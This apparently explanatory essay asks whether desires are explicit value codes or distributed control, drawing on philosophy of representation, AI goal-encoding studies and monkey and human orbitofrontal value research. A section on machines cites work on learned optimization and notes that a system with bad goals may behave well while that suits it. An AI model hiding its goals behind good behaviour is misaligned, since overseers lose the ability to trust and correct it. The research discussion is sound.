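# How human desires are realized in the brain: explicit value codes or distributed control

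## What would it mean for a desire to be explicitly represented?

A desire is a state of wanting something, such as a drink, a promotion or a neighbour's good opinion. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers have developed two broad pictures of what desires consist of in the brain, and many theories mix the two. In the first, the brain contains a state that represents the thing wanted and how much the person wants it, and the processes behind choice and movement work from that state. In the second, control is distributed across many circuits that each push behaviour in their own way. An onlooker recognises their joint effect as wanting, but no single state represents the goal.

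Suppose a woman at her desk wants a cup of coffee. If her desire is explicitly represented, there is a state in her brain that means coffee, with a strength attached. The process that plans her route to the kitchen takes its destination from that state. When a colleague offers tea, another process weighs the tea against the same stored strength. If the kitchen machine is broken, she goes to the café across the road because the state persists. Replacing "coffee" with "orange juice" in that one state would change her route, her answer to the colleague and her order at the café.

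If control is distributed, no single place in a person's brain represents her desire for coffee. Instead, several tendencies, each with its own history and trigger, together bring her to the coffee on most mornings. Ten o'clock prompts her to get up, a falling caffeine level makes her restless, the smell from the kitchen turns her head, and the sight of her own cup starts a reaching movement. An observer would be right to say that she wanted the coffee, but could locate that desire only in the whole collection of tendencies.

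Everyday speech blurs the distinctions between desires, goals, values, preferences and habits. A desire is a state of wanting something, such as coffee, and theories differ on whether it is essentially a matter of motivation, reward, feeling or a pattern of behaviour. A goal is an outcome that currently directs an agent's behaviour, so someone can want coffee throughout a meeting but make it her goal only when the meeting ends. Subjective value is how much an option is worth to the person choosing, which researchers infer from choices such as how much she will pay or how long she will queue. A preference ranks one option above another, such as coffee above tea, and a person can have one without acting on it. A habit, in this research, is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value, as when someone fills her cup on a morning when coffee would make her sick.

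### Explicit, implicit and tacit

The literature on what "explicit" means is mostly about knowledge and computer programs, and it applies to desires only by extension. A common starting point is "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three kinds of representation. Spitzer (2016) describes them in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is a physical item in a system that has a meaning and that the system itself can interpret and use. An implicit representation is whatever follows logically from the explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question never comes up.

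Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic, because engineers built its circuitry to behave as arithmetic requires. A calculator that looked up sums in a stored table would give the same answers but would represent them explicitly.

The coffee drinker with no central state resembles the ordinary calculator. Spitzer would probably say that the coffee drinker still represents her goal, since Spitzer counts structures as representations if they carry know-how and have the function of carrying it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose mobile robots got around real rooms with no central model of the world or of their own aims, was unhappy with calling anything inside them a representation. This disagreement is partly about the word "representation". What matters for desire is whether the system contains something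 that other processes can read, and Spitzer and Brooks agree that the robots contain no such thing.

Dennett gives a useful example of a goal that seems to be explicitly represented but is not, which Cummins (1986) quotes and analyzes in *Inexplicit Information*. The designer of one chess program complained of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, because an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But none of the program's explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from computations about other things.

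Cummins first considers a possibility he finds boring, that the code never mentions early queen moves but the running program constructs the goal anyway. Suppose that in certain circumstances a rule makes the system set a goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances tend to arise early, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, then DEPLOY THE QUEEN will appear as an explicit goal during play. Similarly, a complete diagram of the brain's wiring could leave out a goal that exists only while the system runs.

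In other cases, the program never represents the goal, even during play. A program might consider its minor pieces first and turn to the queen only when none of their moves scores well enough. Its designer tuned the scoring for the middle game, where aggression is useful. Few moves count as aggressive early on, so the program turns to the queen too soon. Or a program could use weak tactics for seizing the centre of the board, and good opponents could respond in much the same way each time, until bringing out the queen is the only way to protect the knights. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal in this case.

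Cummins argues further that even a program containing the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" would not thereby believe that it should. It would execute the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent the position on the board, because that information is available to it as a premise in reasoning. A habit looks very much like such an instruction (if at desk and ten o'clock, stand up), and by this strict standard nothing in it would count as thinking that one should go and get coffee.

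The cognitive scientist David Kirsh asked how much work it takes to extract a content, rather than whether it is present, as Cummins does. His paper "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990) opens with the cube root of 125. The expression refers to the number 5, but a reader has to calculate to get that number, whereas the numeral "5" gives it immediately. On this view, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the reader, since someone who has memorized the cubes barely has to calculate.

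Kirsh thought that printed words mislead people about explicit representation. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) recounts that he listed four features of words: they have a definite location, they keep their meaning when moved, their meaning is determinate, and a reader who knows the language grasps it directly. It would be rash to expect a brain state to have all four. Kirsh replaced them with conditions on processing. Symbols must be easy to identify and to separate from one another, and a process must be able to read them in constant time, that is, within a fixed number of steps. What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it triggers within that time.

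### Four tests

Definitions of explicit representation differ. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required much more than Kirsh did, namely a symbol that encodes its content in its structure, as a written sentence does. But the criteria in this literature sort fairly well into four tests that one can apply to a brain state, though no one author lists exactly these four.

One test is information, which requires that the activity carry the content by varying reliably with what the person wants or how much. Spitzer takes this requirement from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Another is separability, which requires that the state can change while the rest stays the same. Fodor's distinct symbols would pass easily. Steiner asks for less, and allows the same neurons to take part in several representations at once, as long as no two contents have the same whole set of active neurons. A third test is use,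 which requires that other processes act on the state. Cummins's talk of premises and Kirsh's talk of access both concern this test. The last is generality, which requires that one code serve many options and situations. This is close to what the philosopher Andy Clark meant when he measured explicitness partly by how many different uses a system can make of a piece of information.

A signal can pass one of these tests and fail others. A runner's heart beats faster the faster she runs, so a coach with a chest monitor could estimate her pace from her pulse. Her pulse carries information about her speed but doesn't represent it, because nothing in her body uses her pulse to determine how fast she is going, and the same pulse might come from a fever or a fright. Spitzer cites the standard example of smoke, which reliably accompanies fire without representing it, and Dretske's remedy, which was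 to require that a representation have the function of carrying its information. A thermostat's dial passes more of the tests. Its position varies with the temperature someone has set, a finger can move it while everything else stays the same, and the boiler switch responds to it. But it fails on generality, because the setting can be used only for heating a room.

Theorists disagree about whether stored content counts as explicit when the system is not using it. Clark and the philosopher Hugh Clapin would call knowledge explicit when it sits in the strengths of the connections between neurons, provided the system can easily unfold it. Steiner objects that this confuses what a system could access now with what it is accessing now. The coffee drinker asleep at midnight still wants coffee in the mornings, in an ordinary sense, though perhaps no activity in her brain at that moment relates to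 coffee. She could count as explicitly representing the desire on Clark's usage, but not on Steiner's. Steiner's usage is more practical for reading the experimental evidence, because electrodes and scanners detect activity and so mostly reveal wanting that is going on at the time.

Fodor's slogan, quoted by Steiner, is "No intentional causation without explicit representation", but Fodor did not think that everything behind an action must be explicitly represented. If a system had to look up every rule before following it, it would need a further rule for applying the one it had looked up, and so on without end, so some rules must be built into the hardware. Even on the strictest view, then, the question is which items are explicit and whether the goal is one of them.

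### Who asks machines for explicit goals?

In artificial intelligence research, the usual reference on this question is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on the danger that training might produce a system with aims of its own. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching. Optimizing in this sense is narrower than wanting, so it would take a further argument to show that a machine with no explicit objective wants nothing.

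Some philosophers have made the broader claim that having goals requires internal representations of them. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) cites Fodor and Ned Block for this view and looks for such representations in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The researchers gave a model a list of small programming tasks and found 122 components that carried the next step before the model had begun to write it. A readout of these components' activity could describe the coming step about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90 per cent three tokens (word-like units of text) before the step began. When the researchers transplanted the activity into a program in a different programming language, the model carried out the same operation there, in different code, in up to 96 per cent of trials. These figures are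 somewhat generous, because another language model did the scoring and gave credit for partial matches.

That is good evidence of information and use, and some evidence of generality. However, Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model repeatedly goes back to the written instructions, compares them with the code so far, and works out what remains to be done, rather than carrying the goal forward as it works. On this account, the goal is stored most durably in the written instructions.

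Others have a more cautious reason for wanting researchers to look inside a system, which is that behaviour can be misleading evidence of its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with bad goals may behave well while that suits it. A philosophical paper, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), considers the objection that a system's outputs may not reflect stable internal states, and treats this as largely an empirical question. Neither argument makes an explicit goal a requirement for wanting something.

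A desire could count as explicitly represented if it is stored as a sentence, which is an easy standard to meet. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs built around a language model that store their beliefs and plans as sentences. Fodor thought that to want something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence in an inner language of thought. Language agents meet this condition because "their language of thought is English!" They also qualify on theories that identify desires with dispositions to behave. They may not qualify on theories that require a state to play the role it plays in human psychology, because they are built so differently from humans. If a stored sentence is enough, though, language agents meet the standard more clearly than humans do.

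Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, asks engineers to give AI agents capacities directed at consistency and unity of purpose. This is different from asking for explicit goals, because a system might have many explicit goals and still lack those capacities.

Some writers deny that a desire must be explicitly represented. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay by an alignment researcher, uses "want" in what it calls the behaviorist sense. In this sense, a chess program wants to checkmate its opponent if it reliably steers the board toward checkmate however the opponent moves, as though it had an inner goal of checkmating. Dennett's critic of the rival program was talking in much the same way. But one kind of behaviour can be a poor guide to another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap, across a range of recent language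 models, between the preferences they display when tested and what they will work for. The study did not include the newest models because they were too expensive.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject both behavioural and internal tests of goal-directedness. Under one behavioural definition, a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimizes for that goal. They reply that in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so the definition cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. Their deeper worry is that a goal can be described more or less specifically, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A researcher who trains a probe on a system's internal states faces the same problem, because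 someone has to choose which goal the probe is meant to detect. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The worry about grain applies to people as much as to mice. Our office worker might want coffee, caffeine, or ten minutes away from her desk. But the conclusion seems too strong, because the examples show only that a test needs well-specified candidates. With those, we can offer her decaffeinated coffee, or a caffeine pill at her desk, and see which she takes.

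### Looking for a desire in the brain

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Its tuning is how that rate changes with some variable. For example, a neuron might fire five times a second when a monkey expects one drop of juice and twenty times when it expects three. In decoding, a researcher uses a statistical model to infer from the activity of many neurons what the animal was seeing, choosing or expecting. Successful decoding shows that the researcher can extract this information, but not that the rest of the brain uses it, as with the runner's pulse.

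Researchers can record from single neurons with electrodes or use scanners to track blood oxygen across many thousands of neurons. Both methods leave the brain as it is, so they mainly provide evidence about what information its activity carries. To learn whether the brain uses that information, researchers have to interfere with brain activity. A lesion is permanent damage to an area from injury or surgery. Inactivation temporarily silences an area, for example by cooling or with a drug, so researchers can compare the same animal with the area active and with it silenced. Stimulation adds activity, usually with electric current or, in animals with suitably modified neurons, with light. If stimulating an area shifts an animal's choices in the direction that the neurons' tuning predicts, that is about the best available evidence that other processes act on the signal.

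Each intervention can mislead. A lesion may cut fibres that are only passing through, and the brain may reorganise in the following weeks. Stimulation may produce patterns of activity that never occur naturally. A lack of effect is particularly hard to interpret, and the language model is a useful illustration because all its components can be observed. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut off the 122 components from the task instructions, the model worked nearly as well as before. Performance collapsed only when they did the same to a wider set of 250. Yet those 122 were enough to keep the model on task when almost all the other components in the upper layers were cut off from the next step. An experimenter who had tried only the smaller cut might have concluded that the 122 components did nothing.

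Neuroscientists have looked for desires in areas all over the brain. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors the state of the body and helps to regulate eating and drinking. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, send fibres to many areas, most densely to the striatum, which lies deep in each hemisphere and is important for learning which actions bring rewards. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe at the side of the head, links sights and sounds with the good or bad things that follow them. The parietal cortex, toward the top and back of the head, relates what an animal sees to the movements it could make, while the premotor and motor cortex, at the rear of the frontal lobe, prepare and issue those movements. The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, helps to keep rules and intended outcomes in mind. The ventromedial prefrontal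 cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, and its activity in human brain scans tracks subjective value. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies next to it, just above the eyes, and many of its neurons change their firing rates with the value of the options on offer.

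## Do neurons encode how much a thing is worth to the chooser?

The best-known evidence that brains represent value explicitly comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from more than 900 neurons in the central orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two offers on a screen, say one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, and moved its eyes to the one it wanted. The amounts and the side on which each juice appeared varied from trial to trial.

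Nothing outside the monkey fixes what a drop of grape juice is worth to it, so the experimenters had to infer this from the trades it would accept. Call the preferred juice A and the other B. Offered one drop of each, the monkey takes A almost every time. As the amount of B goes up, there comes a point at which it picks each offer half the time. The relative value of A, written ρ, is the ratio of the two quantities at that point:

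ρ = q_B / q_A (at indifference)

A monkey that is indifferent between one drop of A and three drops of B has ρ = 3. If we assume that value is proportional to quantity, this monkey values any amount of A the same as three times as much B.

Real choices are noisy, so the monkey does not switch abruptly from A to B at three drops. An S-shaped curve describes the switch, and one convenient form is

P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + (ρ · q_A / q_B)^η)

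where η sets how steep the curve is. With ρ = 3 and η = 4, the monkey takes B about 1 per cent of the time when the offer is one drop against one, 16 per cent when B rises to two drops, 50 per cent at three, 76 per cent at four and 94 per cent at six. Researchers have since carried the method over to mice, which learn the type and amount of juice on offer from smells. In that work, *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026), the location of the curve gives relative value, and its steepness gives what the researchers call choice accuracy, meaning how consistently the animal chooses.

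### Three kinds of cell

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes the three types of neuron found in the juice experiment. The firing rate of an offer value cell varies with the value of one of the juices on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. The firing rate of a chosen value cell varies with the value of whatever the monkey takes. A chosen juice cell (the review calls it a taste cell) has one firing rate when the monkey chooses A and another when it chooses B, regardless of amount. These three variables explained the recordings better than many others the experimenters tried, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them.

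Suppose the monkey's value cells fire five spikes per second at rest and two more for each unit of value, where one unit is the value of one drop of B. A chosen juice cell fires 20 spikes per second when the monkey picks A and five when it picks B. The monkey then faces two choices. In the first, it takes two drops of A (worth 6) over three drops of B (worth 3). In the second, it takes six drops of B (worth 6) over one drop of A (worth 3).

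| Cell | 2 drops of A or 3 of B; monkey takes A | 1 drop of A or 6 of B; monkey takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value A | 17 | 11 |
| Offer value B | 11 | 17 |
| Chosen value | 17 | 17 |
| Chosen juice | 20 | 5 |

The rates are invented, and some real cells fire less as value rises, but the table shows why the chosen value cell is the interesting one. The firing of an offer value cell for juice A could simply track the number of drops of A, since within a session the drops and their worth go up together. The chosen value cell fires at 17 for both two drops of A and six drops of B. Those drinks differ in flavour and volume, but this monkey would swap one for the other. For a monkey with ρ = 2, two drops of A would be worth only four of B, so the same kind of cell should fire less for two drops of A than for six of B.

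A cell that tracked the value of apple juice did so whether the juice was on the left or the right, and a chosen value cell responded the same way whichever direction the eyes had to move. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the values belong to goods and not to places or actions. This matters for explicitness because a process that plans a reach could not use a value tied to one eye movement.

If this is a common currency, it should cover more than juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite work in which OFC neurons tracked the trade-off between the amount of juice and the delay, and between the amount and physical effort. In one experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to see pictures of female hindquarters, and OFC activity tracked the rate at which they made that trade. This is fairly good evidence of generality, at least in monkeys. In rats and mice, however, separate groups of cells responded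 to the quantity of food and to the delay. The monkey evidence is also disputed. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, report that OFC neurons track the attribute a monkey is attending to, independently of the option's other attributes.

### The same good on different menus

A diner who prefers lobster to steak, and steak to salmon, will normally prefer lobster to salmon without having to think about it. This property is called transitivity. The example comes from *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007), a Harvard Gazette report on the follow-up to the juice experiment. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had found that the neurons tracking the value of one juice did so in the same way whatever the other juice was, which they called menu invariance.

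If neurons use a menu-invariant code, in which each dish has the same value whatever else is on offer, then choices based on that code have to be transitive, apart from noise. Suppose a diner always chooses the dish with the higher value. If lobster's value is higher than steak's, and steak's is higher than salmon's, then lobster's is also higher than salmon's. A diner who picked lobster over steak, steak over salmon and then salmon over lobster could not be using one fixed value per dish.

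Transitive choices are compatible with a menu-invariant code but do not require one, since a fixed list of which dish beats which would produce them too. Behavioural economists can also construct choices in which people quite reliably violate transitivity, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai leave open whether menu invariance would hold in OFC under those conditions.

Most of this work used two options, but the same three cell types also appear when monkeys choose among three, which makes it less likely that they are an artefact of the simpler task. In *Neuronal Activity in Orbitofrontal Cortex during Trinary Choices under Risk*, Barretto-Garcia, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa (2026) gave monkeys three offers at a time that differed in flavour, quantity and the probability of getting the juice. They found cells for the value of each offer, the chosen value and the outcome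 of the choice, and the code stayed the same when the number of options changed. The monkeys' choices satisfied the matching behavioural property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means, for example, that whether someone prefers coffee to tea should not depend on whether hot chocolate is also available.

In the three-option experiment, the monkeys were generally risk seeking, but how much so varied from session to session, and the activity of the offer value cells varied with it. That is hard to explain if the cells encoded only the quantities and probabilities on the screen. However, another group of cells encoded which side of the screen the chosen offer was on, so OFC as a whole is more sensitive to location than the earlier work had suggested.

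### What does a firing rate mean?

OFC neurons adjust their firing to the range of values on offer. If a neuron instead used one fixed scale for choices between ice creams and choices between cars, the difference between two ice creams would change its firing by only a tiny fraction of a spike. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, an offer value cell's firing rises linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range available. If a cell's rate can climb by 20 spikes per second, each drop of juice A adds ten spikes per second when the juice comes in amounts up to two drops, but only two when it comes in amounts up to ten drops.

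Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe partial adaptation in monkeys from one trial to the next and report that the full effect seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. Later recordings in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) suggest that adaptation may never be complete.

Adaptation creates a problem for any circuit that reads these cells. If the experimenter doubles the largest offer of B and leaves A alone, each drop of B adds half as many spikes as before. A circuit that compared raw firing rates would then treat six drops of B, rather than three, as equal to one drop of A. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range does not change monkeys' preferences, and infers that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation somewhere downstream. A rate of 17 spikes per second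 therefore does not correspond to a fixed worth. To interpret it, a circuit also needs the current scale, either built into its connections or supplied in some other way.

Which juice a cell responds to is just as flexible. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, recorded 718 neurons while monkeys chose between juices A and B in one block of trials and between two different juices, C and D, in another. Offer value cells mostly remained offer value cells when the juices changed, and chosen value cells remained chosen value cells. For example, one cell tracked the offered value of kiwi punch in the first block and the offered value of apple juice in the second.

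Sorting neurons into types involves some error even when nothing changes, so Xie and Padoa-Schioppa also recorded 387 neurons in sessions where both blocks used the same two juices. Neurons kept their type about as often when the juices changed as when they didn't, and the small difference could have been due to chance.

Cells that encoded the preferred juice in the first block usually encoded the preferred juice in the second. To test whether flavour mattered, Xie and Padoa-Schioppa ran a version in which juice A appeared in both blocks, as the better option in the first and the worse option in the second. Cells that had encoded A typically switched to C, the new preferred juice, and cells that had encoded B, the worse option in the first block, switched to A. However, the preferred juice always came in a smaller range of amounts, so the cells may have followed range rather than preference.

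Remapping supports the case for an explicit value code because a small circuit that can represent any pair of goods has the generality that a common currency needs. But it also complicates the case, because no cell in that circuit means "apple juice" in the way that the words do. Unlike Kirsh's printed words, which keep their meaning when moved, these neurons change what they represent when the goods on offer change. Such a cell means something more like "the better thing on offer here", and some other part of the brain has to keep track of what that is.

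### Do the neurons obey the axioms of choice?

Economists have worked out the axioms, such as transitivity, that choices must satisfy for a single scale of value to describe them. A chooser that satisfies them all behaves as if it gave every option a number and took the option with the largest. But a collection of well-tuned habits could in principle satisfy the axioms without representing any such number, so researchers have looked for these numbers in the activity of neurons.

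One approach, used by Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex during multicomponent economic choice*, is to offer monkeys bundles of two juices. A monkey might be equally happy with a lot of blackcurrant and a little grape, or with less blackcurrant and more grape. On a graph with one juice on each axis, the bundles that the monkey likes equally form an indifference curve. A neuron that encodes value should respond equally to every bundle on one curve, however different the contents, and differently to bundles on different curves.

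As the monkeys kept drinking, they tired of grape juice faster than of blackcurrant. They gave up less and less blackcurrant for the same amount of grape, which flattened their indifference curves. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a summary on his website, shows that the neuronal responses followed the flattened curves. The liquid on offer stayed the same while its worth to the monkey changed. The result is relevant to separability because the value of one juice changed relative to the other. It is not a full test, because a monkey full of grape juice differs from a thirsty one in many ways besides the state of its OFC.

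The continuity axiom concerns gambles. Take three outcomes that a chooser ranks A over B over C. The axiom requires that there be some probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise:

p · A + (1 − p) · C ~ B

This rules out any reward so good that no amount of the others could make up for a slightly smaller chance of getting it. Suppose a monkey chooses between 0.4 millilitres of juice for certain (B) and a gamble that gives 0.6 millilitres (A) with probability p and 0.05 millilitres (C) otherwise. A monkey that cared only about the average amount would be indifferent at p = 0.64. One that enjoys risk might already be indifferent at p = 0.5, so the indifference point measures how much the safe juice is worth to that monkey.

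Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, measured the indifference points of two generally risk-seeking monkeys, meaning the probability of reward at which each monkey was equally likely to choose a gamble or a safe option. They compared these points with activity in the amygdala, recorded on separate trials with no choice to make. On those trials, the monkeys saw one picture that signalled the probability of juice and then another that signalled the amount. The researchers then worked out each neuron's own indifference point, the probability at which it responded as strongly to the gamble as to the safe option. Amygdala responses to the two options were equal at the monkeys' indifference points, so they reflected the animals' taste for risk and not just the average payoff.

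Most of the cells carried only part of the value, though. Of 156 neurons, 27 responded to probability, 39 to amount and just 10 to both. These shares are probably overestimates, because the researchers sampled about 300 neurons and mostly kept those that seemed to respond to something in the task. In a second task, in which the monkeys did choose, amygdala neurons combined probability and amount, then signaled the chosen value and the choice itself.

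Grabenhorst and colleagues write that neuronal signals that comply with the axioms "do not just correlate with values but physically implement them". That conclusion goes too far, because the brain might not use such a signal to make choices. But the axioms do make the information test more demanding. Many signals rise with the size of a reward, but far fewer are equally strong for a gamble and a safe drink that the animal values equally.

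### How a circuit could compute value

Recordings show which quantities neurons track but not how a circuit computes them. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained artificial neural networks on versions of the juice task to see how they would solve it. Each network had 256 units, of which 80 per cent could only excite other units and 20 per cent could only inhibit them, as with neurons in the cortex. It received the quantities and probabilities of the goods on offer and learned by trial and error from reward. The trained networks chose the most valuable offer in more than 90 per cent of test trials.

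In the first step, the connections that bring information about the offers into the network convert quantity and probability into something close to their product, the expected value. These connections also store the network's preferences between goods. When Battista and colleagues trained 50 networks with different values for one of the goods, the average strength of that good's input connections rose with how much the network had come to favour it. In a network built to mimic our monkey, we would expect the input connections for A to be much stronger than those for B.

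In the second step, excitatory units in the network that favour one good activate inhibitory units, which suppress the excitatory units favouring the other good. A small difference in activity between the two groups therefore grows until one dominates. When Battista and colleagues removed the connections among the units inside the network, it still carried information about value but could no longer choose.

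They also trained ten networks on offers in which quantity and probability never varied together, then tested them on new combinations. The networks still chose well, which they could hardly have done by memorising offers. This shows only limited generality, because the goods were familiar from training.

Battista and colleagues trained 20 networks on the full set of tasks, and all of them developed units resembling offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the training method also required each network to predict its coming reward, and that prediction is close to chosen value. In these networks, a pattern of activity represents the worth of the present offer, but the preference itself, such as A being worth three times as much as B, is stored in the connection strengths. In Steiner's usage, the value is explicit and the preference is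 not, whereas Clark might count both as explicit.

### Evidence from people

Brain scans of people broadly fit the monkey results. In 2013, the neuroscientists Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable pooled 206 imaging studies and found that activity in the vmPFC and the striatum rose with subjective value, both for money and for rewards such as food. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review studies with a more unusual mix of choices, in which people weighed money against snacks, delays and uncertain odds, weighed the number of electric shocks against their probability, and made hypothetical choices about how many lives to try to save.

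However, two goods can produce the same signal in one spot of a brain scan even if entirely different cells respond to each. Human studies also often find value signals nearer the midline than monkey recordings do, in areas that have few connections with central OFC. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest possible reasons for this mismatch: the two species' brains may not line up exactly, the monkeys have had long training, scanners get a poor signal from central OFC, and activity near the midline may partly reflect bodily arousal.

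Researchers can record from single neurons in people only when surgeons have already implanted electrodes for medical reasons. In *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025) had nine epilepsy patients choose between a smaller sum now and ten dollars later. Someone who is indifferent between six dollars today and ten in a month values the delayed ten at six, which gives a personal exchange rate much like the monkey's ρ. Activity just before a decision predicted the choice better than chance in 48 of 50 neurons in OFC, 51 of 68 in the amygdala and 51 of 75 in the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory.

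The average choice-predicting OFC neuron was right only about 60 per cent of the time at its best moment, and combining these neurons across patients raised the figure to 78 per cent. Gill and colleagues interpret their results as showing that human OFC neurons encode subjective value, but they decoded which option a patient was about to take and whether the two options were within a dollar of each other in subjective worth. A neuron could encode both of these without encoding the value of either option. The case that single human neurons encode value as monkey neurons do still rests largely on analogy.

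None of these recordings, in monkeys or in people, can show whether the brain uses these value signals to choose. A chosen value cell might help to make the choice, or it might register the result so that the animal can learn from it. Even an offer value cell could be receiving a copy of a calculation that is used elsewhere in the brain. Battista and colleagues tested this in their networks by silencing the units whose activity fell as value rose, and the networks then chose less accurately. The same test in a monkey requires interfering with the OFC.

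## Does the value signal in orbitofrontal cortex cause choices?

A brain could use a value signal for many things besides choosing. In Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*, Padoa-Schioppa mentions learning, emotion, attention and some aspects of movement. To test whether activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) causes choices, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the animal's choices change.

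By the early 1990s, experimenters had changed monkeys' visual judgements by electrically stimulating area MT, where neurons respond to motion. A weak current biased the monkeys' judgements about which way something was moving, and a strong current disrupted them. The arrangement of MT neurons helped, because those that respond most to the same direction sit close together, and one electrode could excite many of them. In OFC, the cells for apple juice and the cells for grape juice are intermixed, so a current excites both.

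### Electric current in monkeys

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, avoided this problem in two ways. In one experiment, two monkeys saw two juice offers in turn, each for half a second. On about half the trials, the experimenters passed a strong current (at least 100 microamps, usually 125) through the OFC while one offer was on the screen.

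Current during either offer made the monkeys favour the other one. The relative value of the two juices did not change systematically, so the bias was against whichever juice the monkeys were looking at, not against a particular flavour. Current during the second offer also made choices noisier, but current during the first did not. If the current had added noise by making an offer's value less precise, it should have done so during either offer. Ballesta and colleagues infer that the current disrupted the comparison, which the monkeys could make only once they had seen both offers.

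One could still object that a strong current simply stops a monkey from taking in what is on the screen. The experiment with weak current is harder to explain away, because it tested a specific and rather odd prediction. Offer value cells adapt to the range of values available, so one extra spike stands for more value when a juice comes in a wide range of amounts. A weak current adds about the same number of spikes to the cells for each juice. Both juices should therefore seem better than they are, but the one with the wider range should gain more:

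δV_A = (δr / Δr) · ΔV_A and δV_B = (δr / Δr) · ΔV_B

Here δr is the extra firing, Δr is the full span of the cells' firing rates, and ΔV_A and ΔV_B are the ranges of value for the two juices. If u_B is the value of one drop of B, the relative value of A changes by

δρ = (δr / Δr) · (ΔV_A − ΔV_B) / u_B

Suppose the monkey that values one drop of A as much as three drops of B is offered up to two drops of A and up to ten drops of B. Measured in drops of B, A's value has a range of 6 and B's a range of 10. If the cells' firing can rise by 20 spikes per second over each range and the current adds one spike per second, it raises each juice's value by a twentieth of its range, which is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. The monkey should then accept 2.8 drops of B in place of one drop of A. If the experimenter limits B to four drops, B gains only 0.2, and the monkey should require 3.1 drops. The same current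 in the same place should push choices in opposite directions, depending only on the amounts on offer.

Ballesta and colleagues tested this in two monkeys over 97 sessions, showing both offers together and applying a current of 50 microamps. In each monkey, choices tended to shift toward the juice with the wider range. In 33 cases, they ran two sessions back to back with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts. The bias usually moved as predicted, which makes it unlikely that the electrode happened to sit among cells for one juice. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally do when they choose something more valuable.

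The paper calls the correlation between the bias and the difference in ranges strong, but on the lower of two measures the coefficient was about 0.34, which means the difference in ranges accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the bias between sessions. Some of the rest is probably noise, since the current doesn't work equally well every day. The direction of the effect is still impressive, because it is hard to see what else would produce it. Chosen juice cells don't adapt to range, and chosen value cells adapt to a single range for both juices, so extra firing in either group should not favour the juice with the wider range.

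The decision circuit has to correct for range adaptation in the OFC signal, and the experiment also suggests that it applies the same correction to artificially evoked spikes.

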